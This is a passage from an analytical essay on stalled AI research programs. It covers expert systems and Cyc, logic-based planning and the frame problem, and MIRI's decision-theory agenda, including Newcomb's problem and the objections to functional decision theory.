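Developers got most of their rules from interviews. A knowledge engineer asked a specialist how they made a decision, wrote the answer as a rule, tried it on real cases, and went back to the specialist with the mistakes. This was slow because specialists often cannot state what they rely on. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, called this difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an account by a DEC employee, reports that collecting the knowledge also often changes the developers' view of the problem, so they have to redesign the system or redefine its task.

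Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they failed badly just outside their subject. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, liked to tell how a medical program had diagnosed his rusty Chevrolet with measles, as Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) recounts. The program had rules about reddish spots but none about what a car is. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik write in *Expert Systems* (1986) that practical systems mostly relied on ready-made tactics that experts had described to the developers. Systems that reasoned from first principles existed, but they were too slow for anything except research. So when the tactics didn't fit a case, a practical system had no other method to use.

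The third burden was maintenance, which is best documented for XCON. The system had about 750 rules on delivery in 1980, about 1,000 by around 1981, 2,500 by 1984, and 6,200 by 1987. By then DEC's developers were changing about half the rules every year, or some 3,100, about four times as many as the original system contained.

Revising a rule also gets harder as the number of rules grows, because a new rule may trigger or block an old one. The number of pairs that might interact is about 281,000 with 750 rules and about 19 million with 6,200. Most pairs never interact, but a developer has to find out which ones will. Polit had already written that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers had needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over XCON. The company then set up a fourteen-week training course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.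 By 1987 it was rewriting XCON in a new language designed to make changes easier.

None of this shows that XCON had stalled. DEC kept introducing new products, so any method of checking orders would have needed constant revision, and the company was apparently still saving more than it spent. Rising maintenance costs are a sign of a stall when the goal requires costs to fall, as it did for the projects that tried to get from expert systems to general intelligence.

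### Two large bets

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers for reasoning. The machines were meant to make very large numbers of logical inferences in parallel and use large knowledge bases to converse, translate and give expert advice. The government spent over ¥50 billion, or about $400 million.

By 1992 the engineers had built working parallel machines with hundreds of processors, along with a programming language and an operating system for them. The project had not produced the applications meant to justify the machines, and companies showed little interest in buying them because ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper. The ministry offered the software free to anyone. The project's bridging claim was that faster inference would lead to intelligent behavior. But faster inference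 doesn't help a system that lacks the rules it needs, and XCON's developers were already finding that the rules were the main expense.

Lenat bet on the rules instead. His doctoral program, AM, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, and then its discoveries dried up. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb, but its discoveries dried up too. Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they can draw analogies from a vast stock of everyday knowledge. That knowledge includes the fact that cars don't catch measles, which the medical program lacked. In 1984, at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to the Japanese competition, he started Cyc, a project to write all of this common sense down in a logical language.

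Lenat compared the work to priming a pump. At first, people would have to enter every fact by hand. As Cyc came to know more, it would understand more of what it read and need less help, until it could learn from books on its own. Eventually, it would run experiments. Here is how the forecasts developed:

| Year | Size of Cyc at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Just started | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 |
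| 1990 | About 1 million assertions | Pump primed by 1995 |
| 1995 | About 1 million, re-entered in a new language | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007, as many as a typical person knows |
| 2015 | 15 million | Pump 95% primed |

In 2016 Lenat announced that Cyc was essentially done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that it was ready for commercial use. Its knowledge base included the facts that a dropped apple falls and that an apple is not bigger than a person.

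Cyc could combine such facts to answer questions and show each step of its reasoning. The Cleveland Clinic used it to turn researchers' questions about heart surgery into database queries, and the US government paid for a version that stored information about terrorist groups. Cyc did not start learning from books. It could not reliably understand free-form English, so users of both systems chose among interpretations it suggested.

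*Obituary for Cyc (2025)* quotes the summary of Yuxi Liu's history of the project. Liu puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and concludes that Cyc failed. Lenat's early estimates support that verdict. In 1986 he thought Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. By 2017 the project had used about 2,000 person-years and had some 24 million rules and assertions. Not every assertion is a rule, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable, but Lenat got the labor he had asked for and far more entries than he had expected to need. In the terms used earlier for stagnant programs, Lenat had named the limit holding Cyc back and the event that would remove it, but the learning did not follow when that event occurred.

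The psychologist Gary Marcus, who was writing a paper with Lenat in the last year of Lenat's life, called Cyc "awesome in its scope" but unwieldy. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, he considers its secrecy the biggest problem from an academic point of view, because outsiders could not build on the system or learn from its mistakes. This is a fair point, but the secrecy also leaves anyone defending Cyc with little public evidence to offer. In 2015, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc in three decades.

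Lenat did offer one piece of evidence directly relevant to his theory. He said in 2019 that the Cleveland project had required about 120,000 new assertions, only 0.5% of the total, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the system. If new subjects really required so few additions, his theory was right to some extent. But he didn't compare Cyc with an ordinary database system built for the same clinic, which might have done as well at a fraction of the cost.

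Other defenders point out that neural networks also took decades to become useful. A long wait therefore does not prove that a program has stalled, but neural networks produced public results along the way that outsiders could test, such as programs that read handwritten checks in the 1990s.

### Why the boom ended

Investment in expert systems fell sharply in the late 1980s. Many developers worked on Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Around 1987, cheaper general-purpose workstations began to run Lisp just as well, and the companies that made Lisp machines collapsed. One explanation for the fall in investment is this change in hardware, but it does not explain why expert systems disappointed, since cheaper computers should have made them more attractive. XCON had its maintenance problem even though it did not depend on Lisp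 machines.

A second explanation is that vendors and consultants oversold the technology. *The Commercial Application of Expert Systems Technology*, a market report by Johnson, placed expert systems in a line of innovations that included high-level programming languages, time-sharing and personal computers. Yet in 1987 Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, described their system as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to enter operation. Such a wide gap between promise and practice was likely to cause disappointment whatever the technology's merits. Good systems could also fall out of use for other reasons. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* describes a rule-based program that helped design DEC's VAX 9000 computer and in many cases produced better results than human designers. The company's logic designers stopped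 using it when the project ended.

The better explanation for Cyc's missed dates is that the theory behind it was wrong, or at least badly incomplete. Overselling can explain why customers left so quickly, but Cyc had ten years of protected funding and did not need to please customers during that time. XCON and MYCIN support a modest theory, that written rules are enough for a narrow task on which experts can be consulted. Their success was not evidence for the much stronger theory Lenat needed, that the rules for many subjects eventually add up to an understanding that makes further rules easy to acquire.

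The technology that survived fits the modest theory. Banks and insurers use business rules, in much the same if-then form, to decide who qualifies for a loan or what a policy costs. Tax software and hospital systems that warn of drug interactions work in similar ways. Knowledge graphs, which search engines and Wikipedia's sister project Wikidata use, store facts as links between things, such as "Paris, capital of, France". Most of them contain many facts and few rules of inference. People who build them still acknowledge a debt to Lenat. *Doug Lenat (1950-2023)* (2023), whose author works on a project to generate Wikipedia articles from formal statements, calls Lenat's work a beacon. Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc in the mid-1990s, ended up in the same business. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, a speaker from Cycorp described it as the last large expert system company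 left.

### What a funder could have measured in 1990

Methods for detecting the problem were available at the time. MYCIN's developers had planned to track how complete their knowledge base was by counting the counterexamples that forced them to add or change a rule. *How Evaluation Guides AI Research* (Cohen and Howe, 1988) lists questions for evaluating an AI project at each stage. Cohen and Howe complained that researchers were wasting opportunities to learn from programs they had built at great expense.

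A funder could have kept a fixed set of problems hidden from the people writing the rules, had the team run the system on them each year, and divided that year's person-years of work by the number of problems newly solved. Suppose a team of 20 solves 400 out of 1,000 problems in its first year, 200 more in its second and 100 more in its third. Each newly solved problem took 0.05 person-years in the first year, 0.1 in the second and 0.2 in the third. If the gains keep halving, the team will never solve more than 800 problems.

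Such a curve is especially informative about a program that promises a takeoff. Rising costs are normal for a program like XCON, which only has to remain worth its price. Lenat's theory implied that each addition to Cyc would take less work, because everything already in it was supposed to make the next thing easier to add. A funder could therefore test the theory years before the promised date. Each new encyclopedia article required dozens of new concept entries, but Lenat's team predicted in the 1985 plan that after the first few thousand articles this would drop to about one new entry for every ten articles. By 1990, however, the team had decided to encode what readers of an encyclopedia already know, rather than the articles themselves. This change was probably sensible, but it removed the test, and the funders should have asked for a new one.

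Cycorp usually reported the number of assertions, and the cost of adding one seems to have fallen several-fold after 2015. This may only mean that the new assertions were easier, since a bank's written procedures are simpler to formalize than a child's understanding of water. The number of assertions measures the team's input, but a funder needs to know what new things the system can do.

The obvious way to measure Cyc's progress was to test how well it could read. In 1994 its developers reported that it could analyze the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. In 2006 they reported that an automatic method for collecting facts from text produced correct sentences about half the time. Because these are different tasks, comparing the two figures doesn't show whether Cyc improved. Repeating one reading test every year would have shown that.

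Two other records would have taken almost no effort to keep. The first is how often the developers had to write special code. Cyc had two specialized inference engines in 1986, about 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. The developers turned off the most general one in 2010 because the system ran faster without it. A system that needs more special code for each new kind of question is not becoming more general, even if writing that code is good engineering.

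The second record is the list of forecasts. If a project is on schedule, the remaining wait shrinks by a year every year. In 1990 Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning on its own in about five years, but in 1995 he expected it within ten. A single delay like this can have an innocent cause, and in Cyc's case the team had rewritten its entire knowledge base in a new language. The delay was still a reason to make the next round of funding depend on passing a reading test by a set date.

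## Logic-based planning: simplifying assumptions that stay in place

Researchers in logic-based planning tried to write down how actions change the world so that a program could work out what to do. In the late 1950s, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence," proposed a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and deduce which actions would achieve its goal. The broader view that most intelligent reasoning can work this way became known as logicism.

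The logicists started with toy worlds, such as a robot in a few rooms or some blocks on a table, and meant to make them realistic later. Their work led to planning software that engineers use, but not to a general theory of common sense. Most planning research still relies on the toy worlds' simplifications.

### States, actions and goals

In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute published STRIPS, a planner for a wheeled robot called Shakey that pushed boxes around a few specially prepared rooms. In STRIPS, a state is a list of the facts that are currently true. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it adds to the list and the facts it deletes.

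Suppose the robot is in room 1, the box is in room 2, and the goal is to have the box in room 1. The robot has two kinds of action:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts deleted | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from *x* to *y* | Robot in *x* | Robot in *x* | Robot in *y* |
| Push the box from *x* to *y* | Robot in *x*, box in *x* | Robot in *x*, box in *x* | Robot in *y*, box in *y* |

A planner can work backward from the goal. To get the box into room 1, the robot must push it from room 2, so the robot must first be in room 2. It can go there right away, so the plan is to go to room 2 and then push the box to room 1. This world has only four possible states, but one with 50 independent true-or-false facts has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, which is too many for a planner to list.

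Planning of this kind, which researchers call classical planning, rests on four assumptions:

- Full knowledge: the planner knows every relevant fact about the starting state.
- Deterministic actions: each action always has exactly the listed effects.
- No other agents: nothing changes unless the planner's own actions change it.
- No time pressure: the world waits while the planner searches, and it doesn't matter how long an action takes.

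All four assumptions are false in an ordinary building. A door may be locked, the box may slip, and somebody may carry it off while the planner is still searching. Shakey's developers knew this and gave the robot a separate program that monitored the plan's progress and could repeat or skip steps. But the assumptions remained common in the field. Eleven years after STRIPS, Drew McDermott complained in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (1982) that much work in AI still neglected continuous change and the uncertainty of the future, and he proposed a better logic to fix the problem.

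### The frame problem

In STRIPS, a fact stays unchanged unless an action's lists mention it. The logicists wanted to go beyond this bookkeeping rule and prove from axioms that a plan would work. Suppose a robot has to go to room 2 and push a box, and an axiom states that the robot is in room 2 after it goes there. The axiom doesn't imply that the box still exists after the robot moves, so nobody can prove that the robot will be able to push it.

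McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this difficulty in 1969 when they tried to prove that a person could start a conversation by looking up a telephone number and dialing it. The proof failed until they added a premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They named the difficulty the frame problem, and statements about what an action leaves unchanged became known as frame axioms.

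With 10 actions and 50 changeable facts, there are 500 action-fact pairs. Each pair may need two axioms, one for the fact staying true if it was true and one for it staying false if it was false, for a total of up to 1,000. Nearly all of them are necessary because most actions change very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* counts one axiom per pair, which gives almost *MN* axioms for *M* actions and *N* properties.

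In 1991 Raymond Reiter found a way to manage with one axiom per fact, or about 50, plus a few that state when each action is possible. For the box, the axiom is:

The box is in room 1 after an action if and only if the action pushed it there, or it was there already and the action did not push it out.

This covers every action, including those that have nothing to do with boxes. It works because Reiter assumed that the axioms list every way a fact can change. If a colleague can also move the box, someone has to anticipate that and add it to the axioms. His solution therefore removed the 1,000 axioms but kept the assumption that nothing unforeseen happens.

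Fewer axioms also do not necessarily mean less reasoning. To check a plan of 20 steps, a program may have to carry each of the 50 facts through every step, which takes 1,000 small inferences, most of them just confirming that a fact has not changed. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, published thirty years after the frame problem was first described, Thielscher (1999) credits axioms like Reiter's with solving the problem of representation and treats this problem of inference as separate.

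### The gun that unloads itself

In the 1980s, before Reiter's solution, many logicists expected nonmonotonic logic to solve the frame problem. In ordinary logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it can. A student who meets an adviser every Thursday expects to meet him next Thursday, but drops that conclusion on learning that the adviser will be out of town.

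McCarthy proposed a single axiom that facts persist through an event unless something about the event is abnormal. He combined it with circumscription, a rule for assuming no more abnormality than the other axioms require. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested the proposal on a very short story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. There are four axioms:

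1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting kills the person, and this is abnormal with respect to the person's being alive.
4. Every fact persists through every event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

The person should be dead at the end. But two courses of events satisfy the axioms with as little abnormality as possible:

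| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Loaded, alive | Loaded, alive | Dead | Being alive does not persist through the shot |
| Unintended | Loaded, alive | Unloaded, alive | Alive | Being loaded does not persist through the wait |

If the gun is still loaded when the trigger is pulled, axiom 3 implies an abnormality. If it isn't, it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is also an abnormality. Circumscription discards a course of events only if another has some but not all of its abnormalities and no others. These two courses of events each have a single, different abnormality, so both remain. A conclusion follows only if it is true in both, so all that follows about the person's fate is that they end up alive or dead.

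Hanks and McDermott got the same result with Reiter's earlier default logic, a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped invent, and a different way of representing time. AI researchers took the criticism well. The paper won a prize at the main American AI conference, and a revised version appeared as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987).

Yoav Shoham had already suggested fixing the problem by preferring the course of events in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer here because the shot comes after the wait. Vladimir Lifschitz found a way to build a similar preference into circumscription. Hanks and McDermott objected that the right answer now depended entirely on this preference, and that researchers had to know which conclusions were right before they could look for an axiom that produced them.

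The preference also gives strange answers to other questions. In an example by Henry Kautz, a driver parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening. If changes happen as late as possible, the thief must have taken it just before the driver came back, although nothing in the story supports this. Further repairs followed. In 1989 Baker and Ginsberg published another response, *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, in which they remarked that after such a flurry of responses it was hard to imagine what another could contribute.

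### An insider gives up

McDermott drew a larger conclusion in *A Critique of Pure Reason*, which *Computational Intelligence* published in 1987 with a set of replies. In a review, Reichgelt (1987) listed him with McCarthy and Hayes among those who had held the logicist position.

According to McDermott, the logicists argued that intelligent programs need a great deal of knowledge, and that researchers can and should write it down before writing the programs. They saw logic as the natural notation for this knowledge and deduction as the natural way to use it. McDermott had come to think that too little of human reasoning is deductive for this to work. For example, someone who finds an empty soda cup and infers how it got there is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause. Even deciding whether a paper clip could serve as a key ring draws on knowledge of shapes, sizes and bending wire, and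 stating all the facts does not determine which of them a program should combine.

McDermott considered six defenses of logicism and rejected them all. One was that a "metatheory", a second set of axioms about how to use the first, could guide the deduction. He replied that nothing could be said about metatheories in general, and that writing one for each problem took so much specific detail that it was simply programming.

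Several respondents thought McDermott had been too gentle. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared him to a child who has good reasons to doubt Santa Claus but doesn't want to believe them. In their view, logic can show that a finished argument is sound but does not help anyone find it. They also thought it a mistake to write down knowledge without testing it in a running program, since experts leave out much that seems obvious to them. Hewitt (1986), in a draft reply titled *Metacritique of McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, wrote that the real problem was contradiction. One reasonable model of a nuclear plant may imply that it is safe and another that it is not, and deduction cannot settle which to trust.

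Jon Doyle and McDermott had together invented one of the failed nonmonotonic logics. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) largely agreed with McDermott but did not want to give up formal methods. Two agents with the same beliefs may be "competent or comatose", depending on what they want, so Doyle proposed to formalize preferences and plans as well as beliefs. In *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel (1987) joked about disillusioned believers who attack their old faith, though he found McDermott too reasonable to be one of them.

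McCarthy was not persuaded, and in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) he called logic "the only game in town". He said that his own group had produced two formalisms that solved the shooting problem within months, and that the logicists would "keep at it". He wrote that the only real way to beat them was to find a much better method that was not just logic in disguise.

That was a fair reason for some people to continue, but the lack of a rival is not evidence that a method will succeed. In his notes, written fifteen years after STRIPS and seventeen after the frame problem was identified, McCarthy also made an admission that weakened his side's case more than most of the critics' arguments did. He conceded that nobody had yet written down what people know separately from how they use it. All the axioms for the blocks world assumed a very special state of knowledge, and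 even toy worlds posed serious unsolved problems.

### Working on the formalism's own puzzles

The question of whether waiting unloads a gun came up only because of the way McCarthy had written his axioms. It had never occurred to people who wanted a robot to fetch a box. In *Rigor mortis*, Birnbaum (1991) argued that logicists had let "purely formalistic issues" draw them away from the main problems of AI. He mentioned a professor who wanted a one-semester introduction to AI to include Herbrand's theorem, a result in proof theory. He also credited the logicists with persuading the field that the content of a program's knowledge matters, whatever procedures use it.

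Working on such puzzles can be useful. The shooting problem exposed a real error in a proposal that many people had accepted, and it was better to find that error in a three-step story than in a robot. The logicists also went on to more or less solve the technical frame problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Newton, too, spent years on a mathematical difficulty he created by replacing point-like planets with balls.

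Once Newton had solved the problem of the balls, he no longer needed to assume that planets were points. Solving the shooting problem let the logicists derive a conclusion that everyone had already drawn, but their axioms still described a world where the reasoner knows the full sequence of events and nobody else touches the gun.

The wider problem behind the frame problem, how to work out which facts an action might affect, also remained. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The teapot stays where it was, but a spoon resting in the cup moves with it. A robot with a few dozen facts can check them all, but one with as many facts as a person can't, so it has to pick out the relevant ones. Some philosophers doubt that rules can ever capture this sense of relevance. Others reply that people overlook consequences too, so a robot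 need not be perfect, but neither position gives engineers a way to write the rules.

Anyone reviewing such a program can list its simplifying assumptions and check which ones each major result removed. A program that began with four and still needs all four after fifteen years has made no progress toward a realistic theory, even if its researchers have solved every puzzle they posed. The test is less useful early on, because a young program needs its simplifications.

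### How hard planning is

In 1994 Tom Bylander published a proof that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though it may take an enormous amount of time. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would yield a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE. Nearly all computer scientists think no such method exists. The problem is hard partly because the shortest plan may be extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 50 disks is easy to describe in STRIPS, but it takes about 10¹⁵ moves.

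The result rules out a planner that is fast on every task, but it does not show that the tasks people care about are hard. For example, with 500 blocks on a table, a planner can take every tower apart and then build the new ones from the bottom up, moving each block at most twice and making at most 1,000 moves in total. The result also applies equally to people and neural networks, so it is not an argument against logicism in particular.

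Computational difficulty helps explain why the assumptions stayed. Bylander's result is about classical planning, which makes all four assumptions. In 1999 Patrik Haslum and Peter Jonsson showed that if the planner does not know the starting state and cannot observe anything while acting, the problem belongs to an even harder class. Researchers who drop an assumption therefore have to return to much smaller tasks, and their results look worse than those of colleagues who kept it.

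### Better planners for a narrower job

Planners improved greatly in the 1990s, when researchers focused on solving tasks that a person had already described in full. Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst introduced Graphplan in 1995. It first works out, layer by layer, which facts could be true after one step, two steps and so on, and which of those facts cannot be true together. In the robot's world, "box in room 1" first appears in the layer for two steps, so the planner does not search for a shorter plan.

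Kautz, who had devised the stolen-car example, worked with Bart Selman on turning planning into a problem of propositional logic. They fixed the length of the plan, then gave each action a yes-or-no variable at every step and each fact one at the start and after every step. With 50 facts, 10 actions and 20 steps, that takes 50 × 21 + 10 × 20 = 1,250 variables. A general-purpose program then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. These include compact frame axioms, close to Reiter's, so the work on the frame problem found a practical use.

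Most leading classical planners now use heuristic search, in which the planner estimates how far each state is from the goal and explores the most promising states first. It gets the estimate by solving an easier task in which actions add facts but never delete any. Suppose the goal is to have the box in room 1 and the robot in room 2. In the easier task, the robot goes to room 2, pushes the box to room 1, and counts as being in both rooms, so the plan takes two steps. In the real task, the robot also has to return to room 2, which makes three. The estimate is wrong but still useful, and it can't lead to an invalid plan because the planner uses the real actions to build the plan. Bylander had shown that without deletions a planner can quickly determine whether a plan exists.

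McDermott was one of the first to build a planner of this kind, in 1996. Two years later he ran the first International Planning Competition, and he led the group that designed its common language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The competitions gave researchers shared tasks and a public record of which methods worked, neither of which Cyc ever had. Later organizers added tasks with durations, numerical quantities and uncertain outcomes. Planning researchers therefore relaxed the classical assumptions, but mostly one or two at a time, in separate tracks with separate planners.

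In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for about two days. Its planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule, a second component carried the schedule out, and a third compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults. When the engineers simulated a camera that would not switch off, the system made a new plan. Remote Agent also once failed to turn off the engine, because a timing error had left two processes waiting for each other. The error was outside the planner, and the experiment met its objectives after a restart.

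A spacecraft suits this approach well. Engineers know its parts because they built them, nobody else is there to interfere, and there are few enough possible faults to model. The planner did not use STRIPS-style reasoning, since it had to handle durations and limited resources. Engineers who use a planner as a tool only need its assumptions to hold approximately in one place, and they can add other software where the assumptions fail. A theory of general intelligence has to work where nobody has checked the assumptions in advance, and the logicists never developed one that did.

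### Language models as planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with classical planners on 360 new tasks from eight domains of the 2023 planning competition. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205. The classical planner Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Newer language models would probably do better.

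The totals depend on the mix of domains. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all meaningful names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner, Gemini's total fell only to 231. Gemini still recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. In the four it never recognized, its total fell by seven tasks.

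Classical planners still run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, while the language models need large clusters of specialized chips. A language model may also produce an invalid plan, so the researchers checked every plan with a separate program. Classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) combines a language model with a planner in a divide-and-conquer method that solved more than 95% of the tasks in three domains, with some loss in plan quality.

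Language models come close to what McCarthy said it would take to beat the logicists. They learned to plan by training on text and practice problems, without anyone writing axioms. But Corrêa and colleagues gave them every task in PDDL, with a complete starting state and the exact effects of each action. The models matched the classical planners on tasks where all four assumptions still hold, so their scores do not measure how well they plan when a door may be locked or somebody else may move the box.

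## Decision theory in alignment: results and open problems

Classical planning also assumes that the planner stands outside the world it plans for, an assumption planning researchers rarely had to discuss. The program that decided where Shakey should push a box was not among the objects it reasoned about, and nothing else in the rooms contained a copy of it. The founders of agent foundations research expected very capable AI systems to break this assumption, and they thought no existing theory explained how an agent should reason about a world that includes the agent itself.

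### The agenda of 2014

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a program of mathematical research, set out in Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) and six supporting papers. Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing cannot show that a very capable system will keep behaving well, because such systems find solutions that nobody anticipated. In one experiment they cite, an evolutionary algorithm tasked with building an oscillator turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Engineers would therefore need to know exactly what problem a system should solve, and why its design solves that problem. Researchers could not answer the second question until the systems existed, but they could start defining the problem at once.

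Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through every possible continuation of the game. No computer can finish that search, but the description explains why practical chess programs work. Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a similar description of intelligent action would help engineers justify their confidence in a real system. That hope is the program's bridging claim, and the comparison with chess makes it look better supported than it is, because Shannon started with exact rules and a definition of checkmate, while MIRI's researchers had to find the equivalent of both.

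Under the heading of highly reliable agent designs, the agenda names eight technical problems:

- Naturalized induction: how should an agent learn about a world that it is part of?
- Ontology identification: if an agent's goal is about atoms and its best model of physics describes quantum fields, how does it find the atoms in the model?
- Theory of counterfactuals: what procedure always finds the best available action?
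- Logical counterfactuals: if a fixed program gave a different output from the one it actually gives, what else would be different?
- Impossible possibilities: how can a reasoner with limited time assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, some of which cannot be true?
- Logical priors: what probabilities should such a reasoner start from?
- Vingean reflection: how can an agent reason about a smarter agent, whose actions it cannot predict?
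- Löbian obstacle: how can an agent trust a successor that reasons the way it does?

The agenda also covered corrigibility (an agent's willingness to let people correct it) and the learning of human values. Soares and Fallenstein picked problems they considered tractable, meaning concrete and open to immediate progress, so it is fair to ask how much progress has followed in the twelve years since.

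### Newcomb's problem

The two problems about counterfactuals grew out of a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind, and nothing otherwise. The puzzle is whether the agent should take both boxes or only box B.

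An agent following evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction. Taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, because the predictor probably foresaw it. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes only box B.

An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its choice can cause, and box B is already either full or empty. If *q* is the probability that it is full, box B alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. So the agent takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

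Evidential decision theory gives the better result here but a worse one in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be bad news, although it would do no harm. Here are the values that each kind of agent calculates, where *r* is the probability of escaping cancer:

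| Theory | Take box B only | Take both boxes | Refrain from smoking | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | *q* × $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | *r* × $1,000,000 | *r* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Functional | $990,000 | $11,000 | *r* × $1,000,000 | *r* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. It treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and chooses the output that would have the best results everywhere that something computes this function. Two working calculators both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither causes the other's answer. Similarly, an accurate predictor has in effect run the agent's decision function, so her prediction varies with the agent's choice. The lesion doesn't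 compute this function, so the agent's choice makes no difference to whether it has the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with an argument that a causal decision theorist can accept. A causal agent will eagerly accept a binding commitment to take one box if it is offered before the predictor makes her prediction, but the same agent will refuse a binding commitment not to smoke. The two problems must therefore differ in a way that matters for decisions.

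Soares and Fallenstein thought such cases would arise in practice because AI systems will deal with others who can predict them, sometimes imperfectly. Copies of the same program may also have to deal with each other.

### What the philosophers objected to

Defenders of causal decision theory answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. They argue that a predictor could also reward agents for always choosing the alphabetically first option, which would be no reason to adopt that rule. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabet predictor rewards a way of making decisions, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to the action, and any agent can take one box.

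Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed the paper for a journal, published his objections in December 2018. In one of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. Having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So FDT requires him to have children, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that.

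In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill described a more extreme case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the left box sets off a bomb that burns the agent to death, and taking the right box, which is empty, costs $100. A predictor who errs once in 10²⁴ cases planted the bomb because she predicted that the agent would take the right box, and she left a note saying so. An agent following FDT takes the left box, even though it can see the bomb.

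Defenders of FDT reply that such an agent almost never faces this situation. If it always takes the left box, it meets a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases and saves $100 in all the others. That policy is worthwhile for any agent that values its life at less than $10²⁶. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a policy, and MacAskill was asking about a single act by someone looking at a bomb. The two sides have different tests for a good decision, and calculation can't show which test is right.

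MacAskill also objects that FDT requires a fact about whether two physical systems compute the same function, and this objection is harder to answer. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one shows none. If the sign means the same abroad as at home, the two calculators compute different functions. If it has the opposite meaning there, they compute the same function in different notations. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had similarly asked whether a program still counts as a copy of an agent if it uses another programming language or behaves the same way only 98% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares's rule assumes a map of everything that depends on the agent's decision function, but they had no general method for constructing one. FDT therefore restates the problem of counterfactuals as the problem of logical counterfactuals.

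### The five-and-ten problem

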